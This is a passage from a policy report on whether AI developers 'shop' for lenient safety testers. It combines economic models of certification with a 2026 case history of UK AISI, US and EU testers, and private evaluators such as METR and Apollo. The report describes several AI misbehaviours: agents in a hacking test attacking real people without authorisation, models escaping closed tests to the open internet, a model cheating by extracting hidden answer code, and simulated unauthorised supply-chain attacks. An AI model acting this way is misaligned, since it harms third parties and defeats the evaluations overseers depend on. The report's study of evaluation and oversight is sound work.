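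The model also assumes that sponsors can find a certifier at every level of strictness. Chiao and colleagues show that when there are only a few certifiers, they can dictate terms, and the tendency for sponsor-friendly certifiers to demand fewer concessions weakens. Sponsor-friendly certifiers are tempted to demand large concessions, while those that favor users are tempted to ask for less to attract stronger technologies. Chiao and colleagues' data on nearly 60 standards bodies broadly fit this account. Bodies friendlier to sponsors demanded fewer concessions, and this relationship was stronger in fields with many competing bodies.

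Few AI testers can examine a leading model in depth, so the version with few certifiers probably fits AI testing better. A strict tester in that position may cater to the most important developers, lowering its demands to attract them.

### Trying the strict tester first

A developer might also start with the strictest tester and move to an easier one if rejected. Many academics do the same with journals, sending a paper to a top journal first and trying a lesser one after a rejection that nobody else hears about. Farhi and colleagues model this strategy with two kinds of certifier. A strict certifier approves only high-quality products, while a lenient one also approves low-quality products that are still worth buying. Neither makes mistakes. Sellers do not know their own product's quality at first, and a second application takes time.

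Suppose buyers pay 10 for a product they know is high-quality and 4 for one they know is low-quality. The two are equally common, so buyers pay 7 for a product that could be either. A seller that has to apply again loses a tenth of the sale through delay. These numbers are invented, but they fit the model's rules.

If everyone goes straight to the lenient certifier, each seller gets 7. One seller could do better by secretly trying the strict certifier first. Half the time it would pass and get 10, and the other half it would fail, go to the lenient certifier, and sell for 7, or 6.3 after subtracting the cost of delay. It would average 8.15 instead of 7, so every seller is tempted to try.

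Once they all do, buyers realise that the strict certifier has already rejected any product with a lenient certificate, and they pay only 4 for it. After the delay, the seller gets 3.6. Sellers now average (10 + 3.6) ÷ 2 = 6.8, which is less than the 7 they would have had if nobody had tried the strict certifier. But no seller wants to go back to using only the lenient certifier, because buyers would assume that the strict one had rejected its product too.

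Sellers escape this trap if rejections must be published. A seller can no longer pass off a rejected product as one that went straight to the lenient certifier, so trying the strict one first yields 6.8 on average, while going straight to the lenient one yields 7. All sellers therefore go straight to the lenient certifier and gain 0.2, but buyers lose information. When sellers applied to the strict certifier first, buyers could tell which products were worth 10 and which were worth 4. Now they know only that each is worth at least 4.

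In Farhi and colleagues' model, compulsory transparency never hurts sellers, but buyers may gain or lose depending on how sellers set prices. When they extend the model to let sellers invest in quality, transparency can reduce that investment, because a seller that plans to use the lenient certifier gets no reward for exceeding that certifier's standard. Similarly, a developer that expected only a basic test might have less reason to pay for safeguards that only a deep test would reveal.

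The finding doesn't hold if, for example, some customers insist on the strict certificate and will pay 12 for it. Applying to the strict certifier then yields an average of (12 + 3.6) ÷ 2 = 7.8 even when rejections are public, so sellers keep applying and transparency doesn't reduce the information buyers get. A government or large bank that insisted on a demanding tester's report could have the same effect on AI developers.

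The model's buyers are also unusually shrewd, since they work out what a lenient certificate means without seeing a rejection. Farhi and colleagues note that the case for transparency would be stronger with naive buyers. Their certifiers never make mistakes, so a product rejected by one can't pass by luck at another that is equally strict. AI tests are much less reliable, so publishing every result would help readers spot a lucky pass, a benefit the model leaves out.

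Certifiers have their own reasons to keep rejections secret. Publishing them puts off applicants, and a strict certifier with market power also benefits from secrecy because buyers then suspect that its lenient rivals' clients were rejected elsewhere. Strict certifiers would not agree among themselves to publish rejections either, because doing so would make them all less attractive to sellers. According to Farhi and colleagues, the secrecy arises because sellers choose their certifiers, and it would arise even if sellers didn't pay them. Public funding for AI testers would therefore not remove the pressure for secrecy as long as developers decided which testers to admit.

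### The conditions for shopping

Shopping among testers benefits a developer only if it can choose its tester freely and any refusals or bad results stay hidden. The audience must also accept one tester's result in place of another's and fail to account for how the results it sees were selected.

Developers have most of the freedom they would need to shop among testers, except under the EU's rules and, for large American developers, the American review. Refusals and unwelcome results can also stay hidden. Some leak, as Anthropic's refusal of UK AISI did, but leaks would have to be frequent to deter shopping. In the example with prices of 10, 7 and 4, a seller keeps trying the strict certifier first unless buyers learn of at least 85% of rejections.

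A developer can also learn how a test would probably go without applying. Farhi and colleagues quote a complaint that credit rating agencies sold advice on a rating's likely outcome, so that clients could walk away before there was anything to disclose. An AI developer can run a tester's published exercises on its own computers and, if its model does badly, avoid that tester without ever being rejected.

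Whether testers' results are interchangeable depends on the claim the developer wants to make. If the developer only wants to say that outsiders examined its model, it can benefit from shopping among testers even when specialists would never confuse one tester's report with another's.

How well the audience can discount for shopping is harder to judge. In the earlier example, three testers each clear 20% of unsafe models and 90% of safe ones. If one model in ten is unsafe, a model cleared by an assigned tester has a 2.4% chance of being unsafe. The chance rises to 5.1% if the developer could have tried all three testers and shown any clearance it got. Readers can correct for this if they know the developer had that choice. Otherwise, they will underestimate the risk by about half.

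Readers can fully correct for selection only if they know how many results there were. In Sangiorgi and Spatt's *Opacity, Credit Rating Shopping and Bias* (2015), investors are fully rational and a company buys ratings one after another. The company has to publish any rating that investors know exists, since they would otherwise assume the worst, but it can hide one that they aren't sure exists. Investors lower their valuations to allow for this, so they aren't fooled on average, but they learn less from the published ratings and some investment decisions go wrong.

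With the hacking scores, for example, a reader who knows that a developer picked the best of three can add back the 8.5 points of bias. The corrected score still has a standard error of about 7.5 points, whereas the average of all three would have a standard error of 5.8. A reader who doesn't know whether there were one, three or five scores doesn't know how much to add.

Government specialists can probably discount an AI test report fairly well, at least when they know the terms the tester worked under, but small customers and most of the public probably can't. Some readers may also have no reason to try. Bolton and colleagues suggest that fund managers may trust ratings because their pay depends little on how the investments turn out, or because regulations require investments with good ratings. A law that accepted any qualified auditor's report could have a similar effect on AI companies'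 customers, who would only need to check that a report existed.

### Shopping when nobody gives a verdict

Most AI testers don't give a verdict, so a developer is more likely to shop for a tester that accepts a narrower scope, a shorter testing window or weaker publication rights than for one that will pass its model. Each of these terms can make the public record milder, even if the tester works just as honestly.

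Giving a tester little time has much the same effect as choosing a lenient one. Suppose a model has a dangerous ability, and each day of testing has a 10% chance of revealing it. A tester with four days has a 34% chance of finding it, and one with 20 days has an 88% chance. If the four-day test missed the ability, a developer that had chosen that test could truthfully say that an expert team had looked and found nothing.

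Narrowing the scope makes this worse. If the dangerous ability is equally likely to lie in any of five fields and the tester may examine only two, there is a 60% chance that the ability lies outside its scope. If the tester also has only four days, its chance of finding the ability is about one in seven. The tester might state both limits clearly in its report, but a developer's launch announcement could easily leave them out.

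Control over publication helps the developer most, because the developer can decide whether to publish after seeing the result. The company in Bolton and colleagues' model can do this, since it sees each proposed rating before paying to publish it. A developer with only one tester has nothing to show if it hides a bad report, but a developer with several can publish a good report and keep the others as private feedback. Testers that insist on publishing remove this option, so a developer that expects bad results has a reason to prefer testers that don't.

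Outsiders rarely know why a developer restricted a test, so one short or confidential test is weak evidence of shopping. The evidence would be stronger if a developer gave one tester a month and another four days with the same model, especially if it did so repeatedly and the tester with less time published more.

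## Have developers chosen among government testers?

Several leading developers left UK AISI out of pre-release testing in early 2024, and Anthropic did so again in September 2026. An American government institute was available both times, so either episode could be a case of shopping among testers.

### What developers had promised Britain

Britain sought early access to AI models before it had an institute to test them. In 2023 the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, invited the heads of leading AI companies to a summit planned for that November. According to Time, he got each of them to agree to give his government pre-release access to their latest models. At the summit Sunak announced what he called a landmark agreement between governments and companies to work together on testing new models before release. Press accounts listed Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection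 AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, and reported that they would "deepen" the access they already gave a British task force.

Nobody published the terms. The UK government's announcement, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, used looser wording, with companies and countries "agreeing to partner with the institute". Releasing a model untested would break a promise of access to every new model, but a company that had only promised to partner could keep its word by sharing some research or giving the institute access after launch.

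In April 2024 Politico reported that the arrangement was not working. Four people close to the matter told its reporters that OpenAI and Meta, both about to release new models, had not let UK AISI test them first. Anthropic had released its Claude 3 models in March without a British test. By this account, only London-based Google DeepMind had given the institute a model before release. According to second-hand accounts that later circulated online, people at UK AISI and at one of the other companies thought the report was badly wrong, and DeepMind was not the only developer to have given the institute early access. Outsiders could not tell who was right because the terms were unpublished and the tests were confidential.

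The companies gave different reasons. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called pre-deployment testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement" and said the company was working with UK AISI on how to do it. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, objected to companies "jumping through hoops in each and every single different jurisdiction" and said Meta's main relationship was with the American institute.

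Clegg's complaint about repeated tests was reasonable. If ten national institutes each wanted a model to themselves for two weeks, a developer would have to hold it back for 20 weeks. Testing in parallel would avoid the wait, but the developer would still need to support ten teams.

Clegg's remark is also the plainest public statement by a developer that it preferred one government's tester to another's. The preference was convenient in April 2024, because the American institute had only just started work and had no agreements with developers. By May 2026 it still had not announced one with Meta. A company that wanted to put off government testing could have said the same thing as Clegg, but so could an American company that simply expected to deal with its own government. Meta also had less to gain from delay than its rivals, because it published the weights of its main models, which UK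 AISI could then test as deeply as it liked.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's refusals did not last. By the end of 2024, UK AISI had tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, both times jointly with the American institute. The companies' dealings with the US government seem to have helped UK AISI, since the American institute had planned from the start to work closely with it. In these cases, American testing did not let the companies avoid British testing.

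British access then grew. UK AISI worked with a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. On 5 May 2026 it announced a partnership with Microsoft to evaluate high-risk capabilities and test safeguards. CAISI announced its own agreement with Microsoft the same day, so a developer could evidently deal with both governments at once.

### Washington restricts Anthropic's models

The trouble in 2026 began with models unusually good at hacking. In April, UK AISI tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview on a simulated 32-step attack. It was the first model to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Anthropic limited the model to a group of companies and agencies called Project Glasswing so that they could find and fix weaknesses in their own software first.

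Its successors, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, brought in the US government. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) gives the dates:

- On 12 June the Trump administration issued an export control directive that barred anyone who was not a US national from using either model. It covered foreign staff at American companies and security specialists in allied countries.
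- On 13 June Anthropic suspended both models for all users.
- On 26 June the administration let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to selected American organisations.
- On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions. Fable 5 returned to the public worldwide the next day, while Mythos 5 stayed with approved users.

*US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that the administration worried that military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere could misuse such models. The organisations that regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June operated or defended critical infrastructure. A person familiar with the decision told Reuters there were more than 100.

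Read literally, the directive also excluded UK AISI's British staff, although nothing suggests that officials meant to exclude testers. The exclusion was short, and by late July the institute was running Mythos 5 with its misuse filters switched off, which requires the developer's active help.

The restrictions nevertheless changed the bargaining. The dispute ended with Anthropic tightening its safeguards and offering the US government more early access, according to earlier ITPro coverage linked in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The Commerce Department had just taken two products off the market, and no foreign tester could extract terms that way. UK AISI can complain if a developer refuses it a model.

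Axios reported that in the same month two White House offices, including the Office of the National Cyber Director, asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to approved partners. In July, CNBC's sources said that Anthropic and OpenAI now needed government approval for the lists of partners who got their most capable models early, as The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* summarises. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed.

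### The European Union's cybersecurity agency waits

The European Union had even more trouble getting access than Britain did. In early June, after weeks of negotiation, Anthropic offered it access to Mythos. Chatham House notes that the directive of 12 June took that access away within days. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, did not start testing Mythos 5 until September. By then Anthropic had released the next version, and The Next Web, citing Bloomberg, reported that ENISA still could not use that version.

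The EU AI Office has legal power to compel access, but ENISA, a separate agency, got its model through months of talks. A tester that receives each model one version late can still learn a good deal, especially about attacks defenders should prepare for, but it can't affect the model's release, which has already happened.

### Anthropic withholds a model and OpenAI shares one

In August, UK AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its July hacking tests had acted without authorisation against real people and organisations (*Incident Report*, 2026). Most of those agents were running on Mythos 5.

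Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which have identical weights, on 1 September. Anyone can use Fable 5.1, which blocks dangerous work in fields such as biology and hacking, while Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of those blocks for vetted users. The Financial Times then reported that Anthropic had not given Mythos 5.1 to UK AISI before launch, although it had given access to comparable American organisations. British officials told the newspaper they feared that American AI companies were becoming protectionist more widely.

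ITPro reported that this was the first time Anthropic had left UK AISI out of its pre-release tests. The Next Web, following the Financial Times, described it as the first time any major model had been kept from the institute. Neither description is correct unless Politico was wrong in reporting that Claude 3 came out in the spring of 2024 without a British test. In September, Anthropic ended a practice of nearly two years of including the institute in its pre-release tests.

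Two days later OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which UK AISI had tested before release. A Cabinet Office spokesperson pointed this out to ITPro and said that the institute still worked closely with Anthropic. Astra was not the safer model to hand over. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rates it as the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability. A model at that level, given the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

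Anthropic has given no public reason for withholding Mythos 5.1. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026) put UK AISI's findings about Mythos 5 in its headline, but reported that Anthropic had not linked its decision to those findings. No one else has produced evidence of a link.

### The White House asks to go first

On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked UK AISI not to test the two companies' new models until American agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026).

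In justification, a senior administration official told Politico that the developers were American and that putting the American review first had been "our policy with every new frontier model". The stated aim, also reported in Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), was to make sure US systems were secure before the models went to partners.

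The report is dated the 24th, but officials made the request some unknown time earlier. The request could explain why UK AISI never saw Mythos 5.1 if they made it in August, but not if they made it in mid-September. Even then, Anthropic might have guessed what they wanted. Politico's reporters took the withholding of Mythos 5.1 as a sign that Anthropic was complying with the request, which suggests but does not establish the August date.

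The policy lasted less than three weeks after it became public. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had dropped its objection and American developers could again give Britain early access without getting into trouble with Washington. A Reuters account in the Straits Times described the change as part of a softer American line on AI safety, two days after a presidential task force had told developers to report security incidents involving their models.

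Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, confirmed the reversal on 12 October. The Telegraph reported that Narayan had lobbied for it. Narayan credited a recent summit hosted by King Charles with bringing ministers and technology executives together, and was "very confident" that Britain would be able to test the latest models, but would not promise that this would last. The minister told Bloomberg that a country reliant on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *UK says it will again test OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

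Britain got its access back through diplomacy between governments. UK AISI's technical reputation presumably helped ministers make their case, but there is no sign that a developer fought to keep it as a tester. Both companies stayed out of the argument publicly, with Anthropic declining to comment to Politico and OpenAI to Bloomberg.

### What happened at the next launches

The Next Web wrote in September that the Mythos 5.1 decision would look like an exception if Anthropic's next frontier model reached UK AISI before release. Opus 5.5 came too soon to be a fair trial of this, because the White House request covered it. Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November, was a better trial. It came four weeks after Narayan's announcement, which is about the longest that the standard test UK AISI described in 2024 takes.

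It is unclear from the public record whether UK AISI had access to the model. On 25 November, the institute's list of posts included nothing on Mythos 5.1 or Mythos 5.2. This is only weak evidence that it was excluded, because the list also had no general evaluation of Mythos 5, which the institute certainly had in July. UK AISI also gives developers private feedback, and may publish months after a test or never.

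There is more evidence about OpenAI. On 1 December AISI published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which reports how OpenAI's newest model and two earlier ones did on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models broke into it. The testers tested the models with their hacking safeguards switched off, so OpenAI must have given them more access than an ordinary customer gets. They did not state whether they had GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November. Early access is plausible because AISI published so soon after the release, but a test of this kind can also be run in a couple of weeks.

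All three models in that paper were OpenAI's. In July, UK AISI had compared seven models on its simulated networks, including Anthropic's Mythos 5. The December paper may have included no Anthropic model because the institute no longer had one with its safeguards off, or just because it was writing up its work for one company at a time.

| Model | Release | Did UK AISI have it before release? |
|---|---|---|
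| Claude 3 | March 2024 | No, according to Politico |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | October 2024 | Yes |
| OpenAI o1 | December 2024 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | Yes, an early snapshot |
| Mythos 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | No |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Luna | 22 September 2026 | Reportedly not |
| Mythos 5.2 | 9 November 2026 | Not publicly known |
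| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | Not publicly known; tested with safeguards off by 1 December |

### Was Anthropic avoiding a demanding tester?

The timing looks bad for Anthropic, because a developer trying to avoid its harshest tester would have acted the same way. UK AISI published an embarrassing account of Mythos 5 in August, and within weeks Anthropic withheld the next version from the institute. OpenAI's model had come out of the same incident looking much better, and OpenAI kept sharing its models with the institute. The Next Web describes the institute as one of the most direct critics of how leading models behave as agents.

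But Anthropic was discussing the issue publicly. In September it published its own review of four incidents in which Claude models had reached the open internet during supposedly closed tests. In its *System Card* (2026) for the 5.1 models, it raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing recent disclosures about models' conduct in hacking tests. A company can admit a problem and still not want others to look for more problems, but these admissions make it harder to believe that Anthropic withheld the model to hide the issue.

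Its choice of outside testers doesn't suggest a search for leniency either. The private evaluator METR examined Mythos 5.1's ability to speed up AI research. UK AISI had just said that it intended to ask METR for an independent review of the July incident, so it evidently did not consider METR lenient. However, METR's work on AI research does not replace a British hacking test. Outsiders also can't tell whether the American organisations that reportedly had access were more or less lenient, because the reports did not name them.

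ENISA's lack of access is harder to explain as Anthropic avoiding a critical tester. The agency had not yet tested any version of Mythos when 5.1 came out, so it had no critical findings for Anthropic to resent, but it still did not get the new model. The trait it shared with UK AISI was being foreign.

OpenAI's behaviour also suggests that a tester can criticise a developer without losing access. On 28 September UK AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra, in simulations, carried out unauthorised attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models had. By 1 December the institute had tested Astra's successor with its safeguards off. This is one finding about one developer, and OpenAI may care more than Anthropic does about its standing in London. But it is the only case in the 2026 record in which a tester criticised a model and there is evidence that it still had deep access to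 a later one.

### Was Washington controlling the order of access?

Much more evidence points to the White House. It had restricted foreign use of Anthropic's models in June, had a say over partner lists by July, and by late September at the latest had asked both companies to put American testers first. A British official confirmed the September request. In its launch announcement, which Stan quotes, Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as available only to a set of American organisations and said it was working with the US government to reach "a broader set of domestic and international partners". This statement is close to an explanation, although Anthropic did not offer it as one.

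Anthropic also had more reason than OpenAI to be careful. Earlier in the year it had become the first American company the Pentagon labelled a supply chain risk, and the two were still in court over the label when Chatham House wrote in July. A company in that position might leave out a foreign government's testers without being formally asked to.

If the American policy covered every new frontier model, it is hard to explain how UK AISI got GPT-6 Astra before release in the same week. The official may have been describing the order of testing rather than a ban, and American testers may have finished with Astra early enough to leave the British some time. The request may have come after 3 September. Or OpenAI may have read the government's wishes less strictly than Anthropic did. In each case, the White House would still be the main cause of what happened later in September, but only the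 first and last explanations are consistent with a request that already applied to Mythos 5.1.

A rule about which government tests first can keep the second from testing a model before launch. The review under Executive Order 14409 can take up to 30 days and a standard British test up to four weeks, so a developer that does one after the other could wait about eight weeks. Anthropic's 5.1 and 5.2 models came out ten weeks apart. A company releasing at that pace could agree to let Britain test all its models and still launch before Britain had tested them.

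### Did security require a delay?

The administration said its reason was security, and there is a sensible argument for that. A model that can find unknown flaws is most dangerous before defenders have repaired them. Anthropic gave the first Mythos to selected defenders for the same reason, and American officials might reasonably want their own systems repaired first.

It is less clear why that should exclude testers. Giving a model to a few dozen government researchers in London poses little risk to American networks unless the researchers lose control of it. Meanwhile, Anthropic and OpenAI were selling new models to the public. Opus 5.5 was on general sale two days before Politico's report, so anyone with an account could use it while UK AISI was meant to wait. The request made sense only for the version with safeguards removed, which UK AISI needs and the public never gets. Chatham House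 had argued in July that keeping foreign institutes and allies away from such models does nothing to prepare the United States for a crisis and weakens the evidence that everyone relies on.

A different security argument concerns UK AISI itself. By its own account, the institute had given the agents in its July test open access to the internet and had no monitoring designed to stop them as they worked. Its general security monitoring caught the problem only after some agents had been active for days. A developer could well hesitate to send such a tester a more capable model with the safeguards off. The timing also fits this argument, since UK AISI described its new security measures on 1 October and the White House changed its mind within about ten days.

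Nobody involved has given this as a reason, though, and OpenAI's conduct is evidence against it. OpenAI let UK AISI test Astra before release, a month before the institute published those changes. American testing was not obviously safer, either. ITPro reported that misconfigurations at Irregular, a private testing firm, had led to incidents involving models from Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. If poor containment were the reason, several other testers should have lost access along with UK AISI.

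Washington's wish to go first is therefore the most likely explanation for September as a whole, though the evidence is stronger for the launches of 22 September than for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic may have both followed the government's wishes and welcomed the excuse. The best evidence of this would be how it has acted since 12 October, without that excuse, but nobody has said publicly whether UK AISI had access to Mythos 5.2.

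### How observers read the exclusion

Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the withholding of Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent" and noted that UK AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI. When a developer uses only the smaller institute, its model is likely to get a thinner examination, and the public may learn less about it, whether the developer acted out of patriotism or wanted an easier test.

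Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation in London, expected more exclusions and thought it "unserious" for Britain to build its AI strategy on its government testing institute for longer than the next two years. McBride argued that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, so a British-led network of institutes that depends on early access to American models could look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. The October reversal went against this forecast, at least for now, but Narayan's caution about permanence suggests that the British government does not entirely dismiss the forecast.

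Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, wrote that an institute that relies on companies volunteering their models "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing compulsory. A British law could require a test before Fable 5.1 or Opus 5.5 is sold in Britain, and developers would probably comply to keep their British customers. Such a law would have given Britain less leverage over Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic was not offering there. If Washington had also forbidden the export, as it did in June, Anthropic would have been unable to obey both governments, and the model would probably have been neither tested nor sold in Britain.

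### Does any of this count as shopping?

No documented case meets the definition of shopping. Clegg publicly chose between two governments' testers, but his reasons were nationality and duplicated effort. OpenAI and Anthropic were reluctant to give UK AISI access in early 2024, but they showed no clear preference for a more lenient tester and then gave both governments access. In 2026 Anthropic gave a model to American organisations and not to the British one. That is consistent with shopping, but there is no evidence of the motive, and another explanation is better supported. Hiding an unwelcome result would also count, but UK AISI had no early result on Mythos 5.1 for Anthropic to hide.

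The lack of a proven case is only mildly reassuring, because outsiders would have trouble finding one. They learned of the 2024 refusals from four unnamed people and of the 2026 refusal from a newspaper.

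## Do private evaluators check government testers or widen the choice?

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without a British government test, but METR had examined the model. METR measured how much it could speed up AI research, which is different from UK AISI's hacking tests. Specialists would know this, but a customer or politician who asked only whether outsiders had examined the model would have been told yes. A developer with a private evaluation therefore risks less by skipping a government test.

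### How developers and evaluators reach a deal

Usually the developer approaches the evaluator. Evaluators can turn work down because few organisations are able to do it. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, evaluators choose jobs partly by how dangerous the model might be and partly by what they expect to learn, for example by trying a new kind of access.

The two sides then negotiate a private contract. *Frontier AI Auditing*, which describes practice up to December 2025, found that almost every contract was a one-off. Regulators and the public rarely saw the terms on scope, access and publication, and developers had substantial influence over those terms and the timing. Some evaluators found that the developer had updated the model halfway through testing, which made their earlier results useless. Developers also often declined to promise to keep the test material out of training.

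Staff from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, another evaluator, were among the paper's many authors, and they relied on their own experience where they had no published source. They were well placed to know what the contracts are like. They stand to gain if companies and governments follow the paper's call for more auditing, but that gives them no obvious reason to misreport their own working conditions.

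Results mostly reach the public through the developer's system card, the technical report that comes out with a model. Not all cards name the outside evaluators. Google DeepMind, for example, often mentions outside testing without saying who did it. Readers comparing two cards that omit the names can't tell whether the company kept a critical evaluator or replaced it with a gentler one.

METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are testing, and they refer to it by a codename. This is a sensible way to prevent leaks, but it also means that if a developer approached METR, disliked its terms and went elsewhere, hardly anyone even inside METR would know.

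### METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026 METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that shows how such a deal can work. OpenAI supplied the final model, a version without guardrails, and the raw chain of thought, which is the text a model produces as it works through a problem. OpenAI also answered a questionnaire about risk and told METR about internal incidents.

METR tried to measure the model's time horizon, which is the time a person would need for software tasks that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had run in the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimated horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and 71 hours, with a range from 13 to 11,400, if METR left those attempts out. METR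 considered none of these figures robust.

METR still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research. It reached this judgement itself, based on the long-term trend in AI abilities and on other benchmark scores, but OpenAI had supplied those scores.

OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's text. The informal understanding was that they would check only for confidential material, and METR said it had not changed any conclusions or softened any wording because of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. For that reason, METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

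This resembles Bolton and colleagues' model, in which the company sees a rating before deciding whether to make it public. A veto can matter even if the developer never uses it, because an evaluator who knows that a client could strike out a sentence may write a milder one. Nothing suggests that METR did so here, and its openness about the veto counts in its favour. Other evaluators may have signed similar terms without disclosing them.

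### Who pays the evaluator

METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones, but it does accept a large amount of free model use from developers. Foundations and individuals fund it, and METR says it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. Lawrence Chan, who had worked at METR, told Axios that testers have to stay on developers' good side, so an evaluator can feel that pressure even when developers don't pay it.

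Most private evaluators get their money from a mixture of philanthropy and payments from developers. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that rules in other fields often treat a client as a threat to an auditor's independence once it provides 10% or 15% of the firm's fees. Six companies signed the White House accord in September 2026. An evaluator that earned all its income equally from those six would get almost 17% from each, so it would need other kinds of client or another source of money to meet even the 15% limit.

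A commercial firm also has to decide how much realism its clients will pay for. EquiStamp's chief executive, Chris Canal, told Axios that someone had asked the company for a harder version of a popular hacking benchmark that would require models to exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. Canal thought the responsible way to build it was to buy such flaws on the exploit market, where each can cost $50,000 to $100,000 and the Russian and North Korean governments also bid. Twenty flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million. One leading AI company dismissed the concern and said its model could find new flaws on the open internet.

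EquiStamp could refuse to work that way, but the developer could then look for a less scrupulous firm or a cheaper test. A government institute has less need to recover its costs from the developer, and may be able to learn about flaws from its government's intelligence agencies.

Larger firms have a different conflict of interest. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no equity in the developer and should not depend on it, and names the consultancy Accenture as one of Anthropic's evaluators. Accenture is far too big to depend on Anthropic's fees, but the two companies announced a partnership in December 2025 to help businesses adopt Claude. A consultancy that sells services built on a model has some interest in customers believing the model is safe.

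### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. Those evaluators could examine risks that a test just before release does not address, such as thieves stealing a model before launch or staff misusing it. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) had pointed out both risks, in effect arguing for this kind of access.

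The arrangements that followed differ a good deal.

| Evaluator and developer | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR and OpenAI, June 2026 | One model, with and without guardrails, and its raw reasoning | A report, after OpenAI's approval |
| METR and Anthropic, October 2026 | Six staff in Anthropic's offices, using internal tools | METR's risk assessments, with some redactions if Anthropic requires them |
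| Apollo Research and OpenAI, November 2026 | Six staff for four months, covering training, evaluations and internal use | Public reports, including the limits on the work |
| Transluce and OpenAI, November 2026 | On-site staff for six weeks, reviewing OpenAI's own alignment evaluations | Independent findings for the company and the public |

The detail about redactions comes from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). How far the power to redact extends will matter more than its existence, because every developer has some secrets it can reasonably keep out of print. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) suggests one way to handle this. METR worked from both the full and the redacted drafts of Anthropic's report, so it could tell the public whether the cuts were reasonable, but it had to take many of Anthropic's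 other answers on trust.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) named Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its assessors. OpenAI had already decided much of what outsiders should look at. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported that the company had published four areas and seven principles for assessors, including time to fix a problem before anyone published it. Security researchers commonly allow the same delay, but with models coming out every few weeks, it could hold a finding back until after a launch.

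Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out a fairly ambitious plan to look for signs that models try to subvert their own or their successors' controls, and that training encourages them to. Apollo has worked with OpenAI before on testing its methods against this kind of scheming, so the team will know where to look, but it may also end up judging methods it helped to test. Apollo insisted on the right to explain publicly what it could not see. This is valuable because readers who know a report's limits can discount its findings accordingly. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (2026) likewise described the conditions its staff would work under.

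Critics thought the programme was much narrower than promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they discuss anything substantive. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work, that it expects to deepen the assessors' access, and that they may ask to speak to other employees. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but agreed that the pilot fell short of what Sam Altman had pledged on 12 September.

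The four evaluators have separate, narrow jobs, so none can easily notice if another leaves something out. Only OpenAI sees all four sets of findings before publication.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

An evaluator needs to talk to a developer's staff partly to find out what to ask for. *Frontier AI Auditing* identifies only one staff interview, up to the end of 2025, in the pilots that gave outside testers deeper access. A dispute in October 2026 made such conversations look riskier for the staff.

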